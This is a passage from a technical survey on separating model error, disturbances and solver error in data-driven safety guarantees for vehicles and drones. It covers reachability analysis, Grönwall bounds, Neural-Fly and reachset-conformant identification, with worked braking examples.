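| 0.24 s | 0.12 m/s² | 0.12 m/s² |
| 1 s | 0.03 m/s² | 0.50 m/s² |

The averaging error recurs in every run, so the repetition test would misclassify it as model error. Halving the step separates the two, because it halves the averaging error but doesn't change a real model error. The same check applies to the simulation that supplies the prediction and to the safety solver.

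Ebers, Steele and Kutz (2022), in *Discrepancy Modeling Framework*, fit model errors to residuals in two ways. If the law of motion is incomplete, they recommend comparing measured and predicted rates of change, which requires accurate derivatives. If the law is right but the measurements still disagree with it, they compare measured and predicted states directly. Their tests on three simulated systems cover sensor noise but not random disturbances, and they note that an unmodelled disturbance would be mixed with the missing physics in the residual. They also warn that few methods work when the noise is large, and that heavy smoothing can remove the effect engineers are looking for.

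### Parameters fitted to a model of the wrong form

Engineers often adjust a model's parameters until its predictions match the data. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) showed with a simple example how badly this can go wrong. A machine converts effort $x$ into work. The model is $y = \beta x$, where the efficiency $\beta$ is really 0.65, but friction reduces the output at higher efforts:

$$\text{true work} = \frac{0.65\,x}{1+0.05\,x}$$

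O'Hagan gives these estimates of $\beta$ from an analysis that ignores the friction, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Number of measurements | Efforts from 0.1 to 4 | Efforts from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

More data reduce the estimate's standard deviation without making the estimate accurate. With 11 measurements in the lower range, the true value is 3 standard deviations from the estimate, and with 91 it is more than 6 away. In the higher range, where friction matters more, it is about 17 standard deviations away. A bound on brake gain from such a fit would be narrow and would exclude the true gain.

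The usual remedy, from Kennedy and O'Hagan, is to add an unknown error function to the model and represent it with a Gaussian process. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) still recommends this to help keep structural errors from distorting the parameters. In the simple machine, the extra function makes predictions accurate within the range of the data, and more data improve them. It also widens the range of plausible efficiencies, but that range still excludes 0.65, and more data don't narrow it. Extra data at efforts below 4 don't improve predictions at an effort of 6.

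Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true efficiency only when they added realistic assumptions about the error: that it and its slope are zero at zero effort, and that it becomes more negative as effort increases. These assumptions tie the efficiency $\beta$ to the machine's behaviour at low effort, where friction has almost no effect. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) notes that such detailed knowledge of the slope is hard to obtain. With rougher information, its own method gave an efficiency of 0.628 in the same example. One setting of the method gives exactly the true value, 0.65, but it is hard to see how anyone would choose that setting without already knowing the true value.

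For the brakes, the equivalent knowledge is that wear has no effect while the vehicle coasts. It comes from understanding how brakes work.

### Neural-Fly and its successors

A drone in wind is a harder case, because the force of the wind depends on how the drone moves. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, write the force that their model leaves out as

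$$f(x,w) \approx \phi(x)\,a(w).$$

The neural network $\phi$ describes how aerodynamic forces depend on the drone's state $x$, and it is the same in every wind $w$. The weights $a(w)$ are a short list of numbers for the current wind. The experimenters train $\phi$ before flight and then keep it fixed. In flight, the controller updates only the weights, which it can do 50 times a second.

The experimenters flew the drone along random paths for two minutes in each of six steady winds, from 0 to 6.1 m/s, which gave 36,000 data points. At each training step, the program selects one wind, finds the best weights for one batch of data from that wind and adjusts $\phi$ to fit a second batch.

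A drone leans into the wind, so the wind also affects which states appear in the data. A network could infer the wind from the drone's angle and absorb the wind's effect into $\phi$. To prevent this, O'Connell and colleagues train a second network to predict the wind from the output of $\phi$, and train $\phi$ to make that prediction difficult.

In the Neural-Fly experiments, a drone flew a figure of eight under controllers that differed mainly in how they estimated the missing force. "Constant" uses Neural-Fly's rule for updating the weights but no learned function, and "Transfer" uses a function learned from a smaller drone. The table gives the average distance, in centimetres, from the intended path.

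| Controller | No wind | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s | Varying, 6.1 to 10.9 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard nonlinear | 10.8 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
| Constant | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Transfer | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

In still air (the first column), the standard controller already strayed by 10.8 cm, half its error in the strongest steady wind, so a large part of the error arose without wind. Comparing Constant with Neural-Fly isolates the effect of the learned function, which reduces the error by about 2 cm in steady winds and 5 cm in the varying wind, where the controller has less time to correct its estimate.

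These results show that the split is useful for control, but not that each half is physically correct. Only the product of $\phi$ and $a$ affects the flight, so doubling $\phi$ and halving $a$ gives the same force, as does any invertible mixing of the network's outputs with the reverse mixing of the weights. Some error also remains outside this product. O'Connell and colleagues' bound on the tracking error has separate terms for forces that $\phi$ cannot represent, for measurement noise and for the speed at which the wind changes.

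Later work extends the method to other sources. O'Connell (2023) built on it to detect motor failures in drones with spare motors. *Dual Gradient Consensus for Adaptive Learning to Transient Out-of-Distribution Disturbances* (2026) divides the residual force by whether the controller should learn from it. The part to learn includes steady or periodic effects, such as a payload, a wind field or the air cushion near the ground. It excludes abrupt, unfamiliar events, because a controller that adapts to a brief knock will be wrong once the knock is over. This division is useful for adaptation, but it groups a payload, which is a model error, with wind, which is a disturbance.

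### The part of the error that disappears with data

Another possible test is to collect more data and see which part of the prediction error shrinks. *Gaussian behaviors and stochastic data-driven control* (Sasfi, Padoan et al., 2026) analyses this for linear systems with Gaussian noise. It describes every recorded trajectory as a nominal trajectory, which obeys a fixed linear law, plus a random deviation. Data reveal the combined variance of the two, but infinitely many pairs of variances have the same sum, so identifying the division into law and noise requires further assumptions.

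The *predictive distribution* can be identified. It gives the range of future outputs for a known recent past and a chosen series of commands. In the simplest case, with braking proportional to the command and no constant slope, their bound on the next measured deceleration $a$ takes the form

$$\frac{(a-\hat b u)^2}{\hat\sigma^2} \le \Big(1 + \frac{u^2}{\sum_i u_i^2}\Big)\,r,$$

where $\hat\sigma$ is the estimated scatter, the $u_i$ are the commands in the recorded stops and $r$ depends on the chosen confidence and settles to a constant as data accumulate. The 1 represents scatter that would remain even if the gain were known exactly. The fraction represents uncertainty about the gain. After ten stops at 5 m/s², it is 0.1 for another stop at 5 m/s², and after a hundred it is 0.01. If the ten stops were all at 1 m/s², it would be 2.5, and the interval for a stop at 5 m/s² would be almost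 twice as wide as with a known gain.

The proof requires each recorded trajectory to come from its own independent experiment. Cutting one long recording into overlapping pieces would use the data more efficiently, but the result does not cover that method.

The part that remains includes sensor noise as well as disturbances and, if the real law is not linear, any repeatable error that a linear law cannot represent. For the brakes that deliver $u-0.04u^2$, a linear fit leaves an error at most commands however many stops the engineers record. Repeated stops at a single command would show that this error recurs.

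### A nested comparison

Engineers can find out how much each source affects safety by comparing four versions of the same run, introducing one source at a time. Suppose the vehicle starts 14 m from the wall at 10 m/s and brakes fully. Its brakes are 10% weaker than the safety analysis assumed, and the road slopes downhill, which the analysis also left out.

| Version of the run | Closest approach to the wall | Change | Source measured |
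|---|---|---|---|
| Value promised by the solver | 4.3 m | | |
| Same policy replayed accurately in the model | 4.0 m | −0.3 m | Numerical error |
| Replayed with the recorded slope | 2.9 m | −1.1 m | Disturbance |
| Run on the real vehicle | 1.5 m | −1.4 m | Model error |

The numerical error in the replays needs to be much smaller than the error they measure. A simulation that keeps the speed constant during each 0.1-second step gives a stopping distance of 10.5 m instead of 10 m. The replay would then end 3.5 m from the wall, and the solver would appear to be wrong by 0.8 m.

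The first change measures the solver's error only if both versions face the same disturbance. Suppose the solver assumed a slope of 0.5 m/s² and predicted 3.2 m. A replay with that slope would end at 2.9 m, showing that the prediction was 0.3 m too high. A replay on a level road would end at 4.0 m and make the prediction look cautious. In a more complicated game, the analyst may not know the worst disturbance, and a replay against a weaker one can miss part of the error. The change also includes any loss from a poor policy, as in the pursuit game of Vertovec and colleagues, where better steering might have avoided capture.

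The sizes of the other two changes depend on the order in which engineers add them. If the engineers replayed the run with worn brakes first and then added the slope, the brakes would account for 1.1 m and the slope for 1.4 m. About 0.3 m arises only when both faults are present, so it counts towards whichever fault is added last. Engineers can report this 0.3 m separately or average over the two orders, which gives 1.25 m for each fault.

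How the engineers record the disturbance matters more. An inclinometer measures the slope independently of the brakes. If the engineers instead infer the disturbance from the residual, they will record 1 m/s², which already includes the brake loss. The replay then ends 1.5 m from the wall, like the real run, and the comparison shows no model error. Statistical estimates of past disturbances, such as those of Modares and colleagues, carry a similar risk because they depend on the model the engineers are fitting.

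Feedback complicates the comparison further. In a replay, the controller may choose different commands and take the machine to places where the wind would have been different. The controller may also correct for a model error, so the final result in that run may barely change even if the model is inaccurate.

Published experiments usually include only part of this comparison. In *Real-Time Disturbance-Aware Koopman Model Predictive Control for Quadrotors in Spatially Varying Winds* (2026), a small quadrotor flew a figure of eight in airflows of 0, 3.75 and 5 m/s. Two of its controllers had the same sensors, objective, limits and basic model, and differed only in whether they updated their predictions for the wind. Any difference in tracking therefore comes from the updates. But the updates can also correct for errors in the basic model, so the comparison measures the benefit of adapting without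 showing how much of the residual is due to wind.

### When separation is unnecessary

Every design above relies on knowledge from outside the data, for example that released brakes have no effect or that a slope's effect reverses when the vehicle changes direction. Without such knowledge, some sources cannot be told apart, such as worn brakes and ice when every test is on the same kind of ice.

A safety guarantee may not require separating the sources of uncertainty. Van Waarde, Eising and colleagues (2023), in *The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control*, consider all the systems that could have produced the recorded data. The data are *informative* for a property if all of those systems have it, and informative for a control task if a single controller succeeds on all of them. Data can meet either condition even when there are far too few to identify the real system.

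The original hard stop is informative in this sense for a shuttle that always brakes fully on the same road, because every explanation gives a deceleration of 4 m/s² and a stopping distance of 12.5 m from 10 m/s. For a vehicle that will use other roads, whether the test is informative depends on how much space the vehicle has to stop. Suppose slopes change the deceleration by at most 0.5 m/s² in either direction. The test road could have sloped either way, so the brake loss could be anything from 10% to 30%. On the steepest downhill road, the vehicle would then slow at between 3 and 4 m/s² and need up to 16.7 m to stop from the same speed.

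The engineers need no further tests if the filter can always start braking 18 m from an obstacle, but a coasting test is worthwhile if it has only 14 m. If the test shows that the slope reduces the deceleration by 0.5 m/s², the brake loss must be 10%, and the worst-case stopping distance falls to 12.5 m.

Controllers that only need to follow a path can often work with an inexact disturbance estimate. *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that a controller can track accurately despite a bounded error in its disturbance estimate, as long as the estimate follows the disturbance's trends consistently. A safety filter also needs a bound on that error. If the estimate is always half the true disturbance, a controller can learn to double it, but a safety bound based on the uncorrected estimate would be too narrow.

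## Calculations that carry the error terms separately

Once engineers have bounded each source of uncertainty, they need to combine the bounds into one guarantee. One way is to treat each error as an extra push on the machine, then calculate how far the pushes could move it from the motion the model predicts.

### The Grönwall bound

Numerical error does not act on the real machine, but it affects a simulated trajectory in the same way as a push. Let $x$ be the real state and $\tilde{x}$ the simulated state under the same commands:

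$$\dot{x} = \hat{f}(x,u) + e(x,u) + d, \qquad \dot{\tilde{x}} = \hat{f}(\tilde{x},u) + r$$

The term $r$ is the *defect*, the amount by which the simulated trajectory fails to satisfy the model's equation. For example, the simulation in the previous section kept the braking vehicle's speed constant during each 0.1-second step. At a deceleration of 5 m/s², the speed should fall by 0.5 m/s over each step. The defect in the distance equation therefore grows from zero to 0.5 m/s and averages 0.25 m/s. Over a 2-second stop this adds 0.5 m, which is why the simulation gave a stopping distance of 10.5 m instead of 10 m.

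Let $\Delta$ be the distance between the real and simulated states. It can grow for two reasons. The errors push the states apart at a combined rate of at most $b = \bar{e} + \bar{d} + \bar{r}$, where the bars denote upper bounds. The model also assigns different velocities to different states. If $L$ is its Lipschitz constant, these velocities differ by at most $L\Delta$, so

$$\frac{\mathrm{d}\Delta}{\mathrm{d}t} \le L\Delta + b.$$

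Moving $L\Delta$ to the left and multiplying by $\exp(-Lt)$ turns the left-hand side into the derivative of $\exp(-Lt)\,\Delta$. Integrating from time zero, when the distance is $\Delta_0$, gives Grönwall's inequality:

$$\Delta(t) \le \exp(Lt)\,\Delta_0 + \frac{\exp(Lt)-1}{L}\,\big(\bar{e}+\bar{d}+\bar{r}\big)$$

If both trajectories start from the same state, $L$ is 1 per second and one second passes, the factor in front of the bracket is 1.718.

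| Source | Bound on the push | Contribution after 1 s | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model error | 0.05 | 0.086 | 31% |
| Disturbance | 0.10 | 0.172 | 63% |
| Solver defect | 0.01 | 0.017 | 6% |
| Total | 0.16 | 0.275 | 100% |

A perfect solver would reduce the total by only 0.017, while halving the bound on the disturbance would reduce it by 0.086.

The bound grows exponentially because any separation between the trajectories leads to further separation. An error at time $s$ can grow by a factor of $\exp(L(t-s))$ by time $t$, so early errors contribute most to the bound. With the same figures, the bound is 1.02 after 2 seconds and 23.6 after 5 seconds.

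The system $\dot{x} = x$ reaches this bound exactly under a constant push of 0.16. The system $\dot{x} = -x$ has the same Lipschitz constant, but its deviations decay, so the same push never moves it by more than 0.16. The constant limits how much the velocities at two states can differ, but does not determine whether they bring the states together or drive them apart.

The braking vehicle falls between these cases. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, because a speed difference of 1 m/s changes the distance between two vehicles by 1 m every second. If the errors together reduce its deceleration by 0.16 m/s², then after 2 seconds it is 0.32 m closer to the wall and 0.32 m/s faster than predicted. The Grönwall bound on this deviation is 1.02.

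### A recipe for the value function

The Grönwall bound compares two trajectories with the same commands, whereas a controller can react to a deviation. The safety game allows for such reactions, so it can give a less cautious answer:

1. Find a set $\mathcal{E}(x,u)$ that contains the model error, for example from a learned bound, and a set $\mathcal{D}$ that contains the disturbance.
2. Let the opponent in the game choose from both sets. With $p = \nabla V$, the Hamiltonian becomes
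$$H(x,p) = \max_{u\in\mathcal{U}}\;\min_{e\in\mathcal{E}(x,u),\;d\in\mathcal{D}}\; p\cdot\big(\hat{f}(x,u)+e+d\big).$$
3. Solve the game numerically to obtain $\tilde{V}$.
4. Find a certified limit $\bar{\varepsilon}$ on how far $\tilde{V}$ can exceed the exact solution of this game, and subtract it. A state counts as safe only if $\tilde{V}(x,t) - \bar{\varepsilon}$ is positive.

This recipe is an inference from separate results rather than a single theorem. Wang and colleagues' lemma justifies the first two steps. Bajelani, Strong and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Direct Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Safe Set Computation under Measurement Noise*, show that a lower Hamiltonian gives a lower value function, so a stronger opponent cannot make a state look safer. Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues provide a numerical limit for the fourth step. Together these give

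$$\tilde{V} - \bar{\varepsilon} \;\le\; V_{\text{game}} \;\le\; V_{\text{real}}.$$

The numerical certificate must apply to the game with the enlarged sets. A certificate for the model without errors would not cover it.

With the bounds from the table, the vehicle's deceleration is at least $5 - 0.05 - 0.10 = 4.85$ m/s², and it needs 10.31 m to stop from 10 m/s. Suppose the computed value function is exact at the final time and satisfies its equation to within 0.01 m/s over a 3-second horizon. The numerical deduction is then 0.03 m, and the filter must start braking at 10.34 m.

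Engineers can easily count an error twice. If they fit $\mathcal{E}$ to residuals from many different roads, $\mathcal{E}$ already includes the effect of slopes. If the fitted bound is 0.15 m/s² and they add another 0.10 m/s² for slopes, the required distance rises from 10.31 to 10.53 m only because they counted the slopes twice.

When the bounds are probabilistic, engineers add their failure probabilities using the union bound. Suppose the model-error bound has a 1% chance of being wrong, the disturbance has a 0.1% chance of leaving its set during a run, and a numerical bound estimated from samples has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. A run is then safe with probability at least 98.8%. A proven numerical bound would add nothing to the sum.

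Over many runs, only some of the failure probabilities grow. If 100 runs use the same model and value function, the error bounds on these are either right for every run or wrong for every run, so the 1.1% chance that they are wrong counts once. The wind can leave its assumed set on any run, so its 0.1% chance of doing so counts 100 times, which adds 10%. The total is 11.1%, so the chance that all 100 runs are safe is at least 88.9%.

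### A Hamiltonian from noisy recordings

Bajelani and colleagues apply the second step without fitting a model. Each recording consists of a measured state $x_i$, a control $u_i$ and a measured rate of change $v_i$. They ask what the rate of change could be at a different state $x$ under the same control. The answer lies within a ball around $v_i$ of radius

$$\rho_i(x) = L_x\big(\|x-x_i\|+\sigma_x\big) + 2L_d\,\bar{d} + \sigma_v,$$

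where $L_x$ and $L_d$ limit how strongly the state and the disturbance affect the motion, and $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_v$ are the largest measurement errors. The disturbance counts twice because it may have been at one extreme during the recording and may be at the other during operation.

If engineers calculate the rate of change from two state readings taken a time $T_s$ apart, $\sigma_v$ must cover the averaging and noise errors described earlier. When the state never changes faster than $M$, they can use

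$$\sigma_v = \tfrac{1}{2}L_x M T_s + \frac{2\sigma_x}{T_s}.$$

The sum is smallest when $T_s = 2\sqrt{\sigma_x/(L_xM)}$. Bajelani and colleagues neglect higher-order terms in $T_s$, but the averaging part already covers these if the control and the disturbance stay constant between readings. The state moves by at most $Ms$ in a time $s$, so its rate of change shifts by at most $L_xMs$. The average of this bound over the interval between readings is $\tfrac{1}{2}L_xMT_s$.

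Suppose engineers record the vehicle's deceleration at one speed and want a bound at a speed 0.5 m/s away. Air drag gives $L_x = 0.2$ per second, slopes change the deceleration by up to 0.5 m/s² either way, speed readings are accurate to within 0.02 m/s, and the deceleration never exceeds 6 m/s². The best interval between readings is then 0.26 seconds.

| Source | Contribution to the radius |
|---|---|
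| Difference in speed | 0.100 m/s² |
| Noise in the recorded speed | 0.004 m/s² |
| Change of slope | 1.000 m/s² |
| Calculating the deceleration | 0.310 m/s² |
| Total | 1.414 m/s² |

A recorded deceleration of 5 m/s² therefore guarantees only about 3.6 m/s² at the other speed.

The method repeats this calculation for every recording and keeps the best guaranteed result:

$$\hat{H}(x,p) = \max_i\big(p\cdot v_i - \|p\|\,\rho_i(x)\big)$$

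This never exceeds the true Hamiltonian, because each recording gives a cautious estimate for a control that is actually available.

With enough data, the double allowance for disturbances does no harm. Suppose the brakes provide 4.5 m/s² on a level road, and ignore the other errors. A recording on the steepest uphill road shows a deceleration of 5.0 m/s². Subtracting the double allowance of 1.0 m/s² gives 4.0 m/s², exactly the deceleration on the steepest downhill road. A downhill recording would give only 3.0 m/s², but the calculation keeps the maximum. Bajelani and colleagues prove that the allowance cancels when the disturbance simply adds to the motion and the data include the most favourable disturbance together with the best control at every state. The measurement errors remain however much data the engineers collect.

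Taking the maximum also makes the method sensitive to a wrong disturbance bound. If one recording came from an uphill road that added 0.8 m/s² instead of the assumed 0.5, it would show 5.3 m/s² and appear to guarantee 4.3. The maximum would select this faulty recording, although the vehicle would have only 4.0 m/s² on an ordinary downhill road.

The guarantee applies to the exact solution of the game with this Hamiltonian. It does not cover solver error, so the fourth step of the recipe is still necessary. The measurement terms cover noise in the recordings, so a filter that reads a noisy state during operation needs a separate margin for that noise.

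### Sets of models consistent with the data

Alanwar, Koch and colleagues take a similar approach to forward reachable sets, propagating every model that could have produced the recordings instead of choosing one best model. They introduced this approach in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis Using Matrix Zonotopes* (2020) and extended it in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis from Noisy Data* (2021).

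For a linear system, they collect the states before each step in a matrix $X_-$, the controls in $U_-$ and the states after each step in $X_+$. If $W_-$ contains the unknown noise, the data satisfy $X_+ = AX_- + BU_- + W_-$. Solving for the model gives

$$[A\;\;B] = (X_+ - W_-)\begin{bmatrix}X_-\\U_-\end{bmatrix}^{\dagger},$$

where $\dagger$ denotes the pseudoinverse, which acts as an inverse here if the states and controls vary enough. Replacing $W_-$ by the set of all allowed noise turns the single model into a *matrix zonotope*, a zonotope whose centre and generators are matrices. The true model is in this set, so the reachable sets computed from it contain the true ones.

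Suppose the speed of a vehicle half a second later is $av + bu + w$, with $a$ and $b$ unknown and $w$ at most 0.05 m/s in size. In one recording the vehicle coasts from 10 m/s and ends at 9.98 m/s. In another it brakes from 10 m/s with a command of 5 m/s² and ends at 7.77 m/s. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the noise in the two recordings, then

$$a = 0.998 - 0.1\,w_1, \qquad b = -0.442 + 0.2\,(w_1 - w_2).$$

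The next step starts between 7.8 and 8.2 m/s and uses the same braking command. The centre of the new set is $8 \times 0.998 - 5 \times 0.442 = 5.774$ m/s.

| Source | Half-width |
|---|---|
| Starting speed | 0.200 m/s |
| Uncertain model | 0.061 m/s |
| New noise | 0.050 m/s |
| Total | 0.311 m/s |

The speed after the step therefore lies between 5.46 and 6.09 m/s. If the true values are $a = 1$ and $b = -0.45$, the exact range is 5.50 to 6.00 m/s. The noise $w_1$ affects $a$ and $b$ in opposite directions, so its effects partly cancel. Separate intervals for $a$ and $b$ would lose this cancellation and more than double the model's contribution.

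Repeating an experiment does not narrow this model set. Suppose a second coasting test from 10 m/s ends at 10.04 m/s. The basic method averages the two results and allows the noise to be at its limit in both, so $10a$ lies between 9.96 and 10.06. But the first test alone limits $10a$ to between 9.93 and 10.03, and the second limits it to between 9.99 and 10.09, so only values from 9.99 to 10.03 satisfy both.

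In the 2021 paper, Alanwar and colleagues add constraints that exclude combinations of noise that no single model can explain. The same constraints can include prior knowledge, such as the fact that two variables do not affect each other. The constraints make the computation much slower. In a simulated example with five state variables and 30 data points, the basic method took about 8 milliseconds, the constrained one 12 seconds, and the one with prior knowledge 20 seconds.

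All these versions require engineers to know the noise set beforehand. If they had assumed a limit of 0.02 m/s in the coasting tests, the constrained method would have found no consistent model, which would have revealed the mistake. The basic method would have returned 9.99 to 10.03 without warning. If the noise was small during the recordings, neither method could show that the assumed limit was too low for later use.

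Sensor noise is harder to include because each reading is both the result of one step and the start of the next. The error in the next step then depends on the unknown matrix $A$ as well as on the sensor. Alanwar and colleagues guarantee the result only when given a bound on this combined error, which they calculated from the true $A$ in their simulation. They also offer a practical version that needs only the limits on the sensor's error. It gave the smallest sets in the simulation, but its guarantee holds only if the recordings include the most extreme errors.

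### Separate sets for nonlinear systems

For a nonlinear system, Alanwar and colleagues fit a straight-line model $M$ near the centre of the current set and add three error sets:

$$\mathcal{R}_{k+1} = M(\mathcal{R}_k \times \mathcal{U}_k)\;\oplus\;\mathcal{Z}_w\;\oplus\;\mathcal{Z}_L\;\oplus\;\mathcal{Z}_\epsilon$$

$\mathcal{Z}_w$ contains the noise and must again be known beforehand. $\mathcal{Z}_L$ covers the mismatch at the recorded points between the fitted line and the true law, including the law's curvature. The method computes $\mathcal{Z}_L$ from the largest and smallest residuals and widens it because the residuals contain noise. $\mathcal{Z}_\epsilon$ covers states that lie between the recorded points.

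Suppose engineers test full braking from 8, 9 and 10 m/s, with noise of at most 0.02 m/s. The speeds half a second later are 5.42, 6.36 and 7.24 m/s. The best straight line is $6.34 + 0.91(v-9)$, which leaves residuals of −0.01, 0.02 and −0.01 m/s. For starting speeds between 8.5 and 9.5 m/s, the next step is as follows.

| Part of the calculation | Range |
|---|---|
| Straight-line prediction | 5.885 to 6.795 m/s |
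| New noise, $\mathcal{Z}_w$ | −0.02 to 0.02 m/s |
| Mismatch at the data, $\mathcal{Z}_L$ | −0.03 to 0.04 m/s |
| Gaps between the data, $\mathcal{Z}_\epsilon$ | −0.03 to 0.03 m/s |
| Total | 5.805 to 6.885 m/s |

The gap allowance in this table assumes the engineers know that the true law's slope is between 0.85 and 0.95, so the true slope differs from the fitted one by at most 0.06. No speed in the range is more than 0.5 m/s from a recorded speed.

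The published method uses less information, namely the Lipschitz constant $L$ of the true law and the greatest distance $\delta$ from any state to the nearest recorded point. The 2020 paper sets the allowance to $L\delta$, and the 2021 paper sets it to half of that. Neither allowance is always large enough, because both proofs limit only how much the true law changes between a recorded point and a nearby state, and the fitted line changes over that distance too. Suppose noise-free readings are 0 at $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 1$, so the line predicts 1.5 at $x = 1.5$. If the true law has a Lipschitz constant of 2, its value there could be 0. The error would then be 1.5, but with $\delta = 0.5$, $L\delta$ is only 1.

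A safe allowance adds the Lipschitz constant of the fitted line to that of the true law before multiplying by $\delta$. In the braking example this gives $(0.95+0.91)\times 0.5 = 0.93$ m/s, and the total range becomes 4.9 to 7.8 m/s. The gap term is then larger than all the other errors combined, although the line fits the data to within 0.02 m/s. More closely spaced tests or better knowledge of the slope would reduce the gap term.

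The Lipschitz constant is hard to find. Alanwar and colleagues suggest estimating it as the steepest slope between any two recorded points, but this can miss a steeper part between them.

In a simulation of a chemical reactor, the sets from the linear method did not contain the true sets. The nonlinear method gave larger sets with a theoretical guarantee. The nonlinear method was also applied to a small car, using data from other drives and an assumed noise limit of 0.05. The predicted sets enclosed the car's path, but each prediction covered only one step.

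### Random noise with an uncertain parameter

All these methods assume that the noise can be at its limit on every step. Badings and colleagues avoid this assumption by describing the wind with probabilities, though they describe their drone's mass with a range. They do not need to know the wind's distribution, but they need independent samples from it.

Their method divides the permitted states into a finite number of regions and estimates the probability of moving from one to another. Suppose their drone starts at rest and applies a thrust of 5 newtons for one second. If its mass is between 0.75 and 1.25 kg, its final speed without wind is between 4.0 and 6.7 m/s. Each sample of the wind shifts this whole interval. If a region covers speeds from 3 to 8 m/s, a gust that adds 1 m/s leaves the interval inside the region, but a gust that adds 2 m/s moves part of it outside.

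If the interval lies entirely inside the region for 900 of 1,000 wind samples and partly inside for another 60, the observed probability of reaching the region is between 90% and 96%, depending on the mass. The method widens this range to account for the limited number of samples. The result is an *interval Markov decision process*, a finite model in which each transition has a range of possible probabilities. A standard algorithm then finds the actions that maximise the worst-case probability of reaching the goal safely, given those ranges.

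For every mass in the range, the drone is guaranteed to succeed with at least a stated probability, provided the estimated ranges are correct. They are correct with a chosen confidence. If the probability is 95% and the confidence is 99%, the union bound gives an overall success rate of at least 94%.

The method leaves out measurement noise, because the controller receives the exact state. It also assumes a linear model and noise that is independent from step to step, so it does not cover a gust that lasts for several steps unless engineers add the gust as an uncertain parameter.

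### A controller with separate bounds

Razani (2026), in *Data-Driven Sparse Identification and Robust Tube-Based Predictive Control for Multivariable Chaotic Systems*, uses separate error bounds in a controller designed to make one simulated chaotic system follow another. Small differences grow exponentially in a chaotic system, so a Grönwall bound on the uncontrolled motion would soon be too large to be useful.

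A *tube controller* plans a path using a model without disturbances, then uses feedback to pull the real system back towards that path. The tube is the region around the path that the system never leaves while the disturbances stay within their bounds. In Razani's design, the feedback shrinks one component of any deviation by 5.8% and the other by 7.7% in each 5-millisecond step. The effect of a constant disturbance can therefore build up to at most about 17 times its effect in a single step.

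Razani separates identification error (the error of the fitted model) from disturbances that enter through the input, because better identification reduces only the identification error. The bound on this error is the largest residual plus an allowance for gaps in the data. The allowance includes the Lipschitz constants of both the true and fitted laws. The table shows the size of each term for the controller's two channels.

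| Source | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input disturbance | 10 | 2.5 |
| Margin for changes between control updates | 11 | 11 |
| Identification error | at most 0.29 | at most 0.29 |

The proofs base the tube on identification error alone, but the simulated controller uses only the other two terms because Razani considers identification error negligible. Adding 0.29 to each channel would have closed this gap with little downside.

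The identification error is so small partly because the training data contained no measurement noise, the rates of change were exact, and the list of candidate formulas included the correct ones. The analysis leaves out measurement noise and errors in the estimated rates of change, both of which would make the fitted model less accurate on a real machine.

The margin for changes between updates is the largest term in both channels, and Razani does not derive it. Razani first set it to 2, and the system left the tube on 5 of 20,000 steps in one channel and 4 in the other. After Razani raised it to 11, the system stayed inside. Even so, the new total for the first channel is 21, less than the largest disturbance in the earlier simulation, which was 21.1.

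## Uncertainty sets fitted to measured behaviour

Razani enlarged the margin until the simulated system stayed inside its tube. *Reachset-conformant identification* turns this kind of adjustment into an optimisation problem. Engineers keep their nominal model, add uncertain variables, and compute the smallest bounds on those variables for which the model's reachable sets contain every measured run. They don't need to know the size of the disturbance or model error beforehand.

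### From measured runs to a linear program

The uncertain variables can enter the model in four places: the initial state, the inputs, the equation of motion, and the output equation, which relates the state to the sensor readings. Engineers choose where each variable enters and leave only its size open. If $\alpha$ is the list of sizes, $y_k^{(m)}$ the reading at step $k$ of run $m$, and $\mathcal{Y}_k^{(m)}(\alpha)$ the model's reachable set of outputs at that step, the problem is

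$$\min_{\alpha \ge 0}\; \sum_{m}\sum_{k} \text{size}\big(\mathcal{Y}_k^{(m)}(\alpha)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_k^{(m)} \in \mathcal{Y}_k^{(m)}(\alpha)\ \text{ for every } k \text{ and } m.$$

For the speed of the braking vehicle, with half-second steps, a simple model is

$$v_{k+1} = v_k - 0.5\,u_k + w_k, \qquad y_k = v_k + n_k.$$

The disturbance $w_k$ is at most $\alpha_w$ in size and the sensor noise $n_k$ at most $\alpha_n$. After $k$ steps, the disturbances can have added up to $k\alpha_w$, so the reachable set extends $k\alpha_w + \alpha_n$ on either side of the nominal speed. Suppose the vehicle brakes fully from a known speed with brakes at 90%, and the next three readings are 0.27, 0.48 and 0.77 m/s above the nominal speeds. Adding up the half-widths for the three steps gives the cost, and each reading gives one constraint:

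$$\min\; 6\alpha_w + 3\alpha_n \quad \text{subject to} \quad \alpha_w + \alpha_n \ge 0.27,\;\; 2\alpha_w + \alpha_n \ge 0.48,\;\; 3\alpha_w + \alpha_n \ge 0.77$$

This is a linear program with solution $\alpha_w = 0.25$ and $\alpha_n = 0.02$ m/s. Larger problems are still linear programs if the uncertainty sets are zonotopes with fixed directions and any nonlinear model is linearised along each nominal run.

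The model now contains the data, but the 0.25 m/s modelled as a disturbance comes from the worn brakes. Because the set is symmetric, the model also includes braking at 5.5 m/s², which the vehicle cannot achieve. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (Lützow and Althoff, 2024) lets the program shift the centre of each set if the model is linear. Shifting the centre of the disturbance set to 0.25 m/s would leave only the noise of 0.02 m/s to cover and reduce the total of the half-widths from 1.56 to 0.06 m/s. But the shifted model would predict that a coasting vehicle gains 0.25 m/s every half second, because all the data came from full braking.

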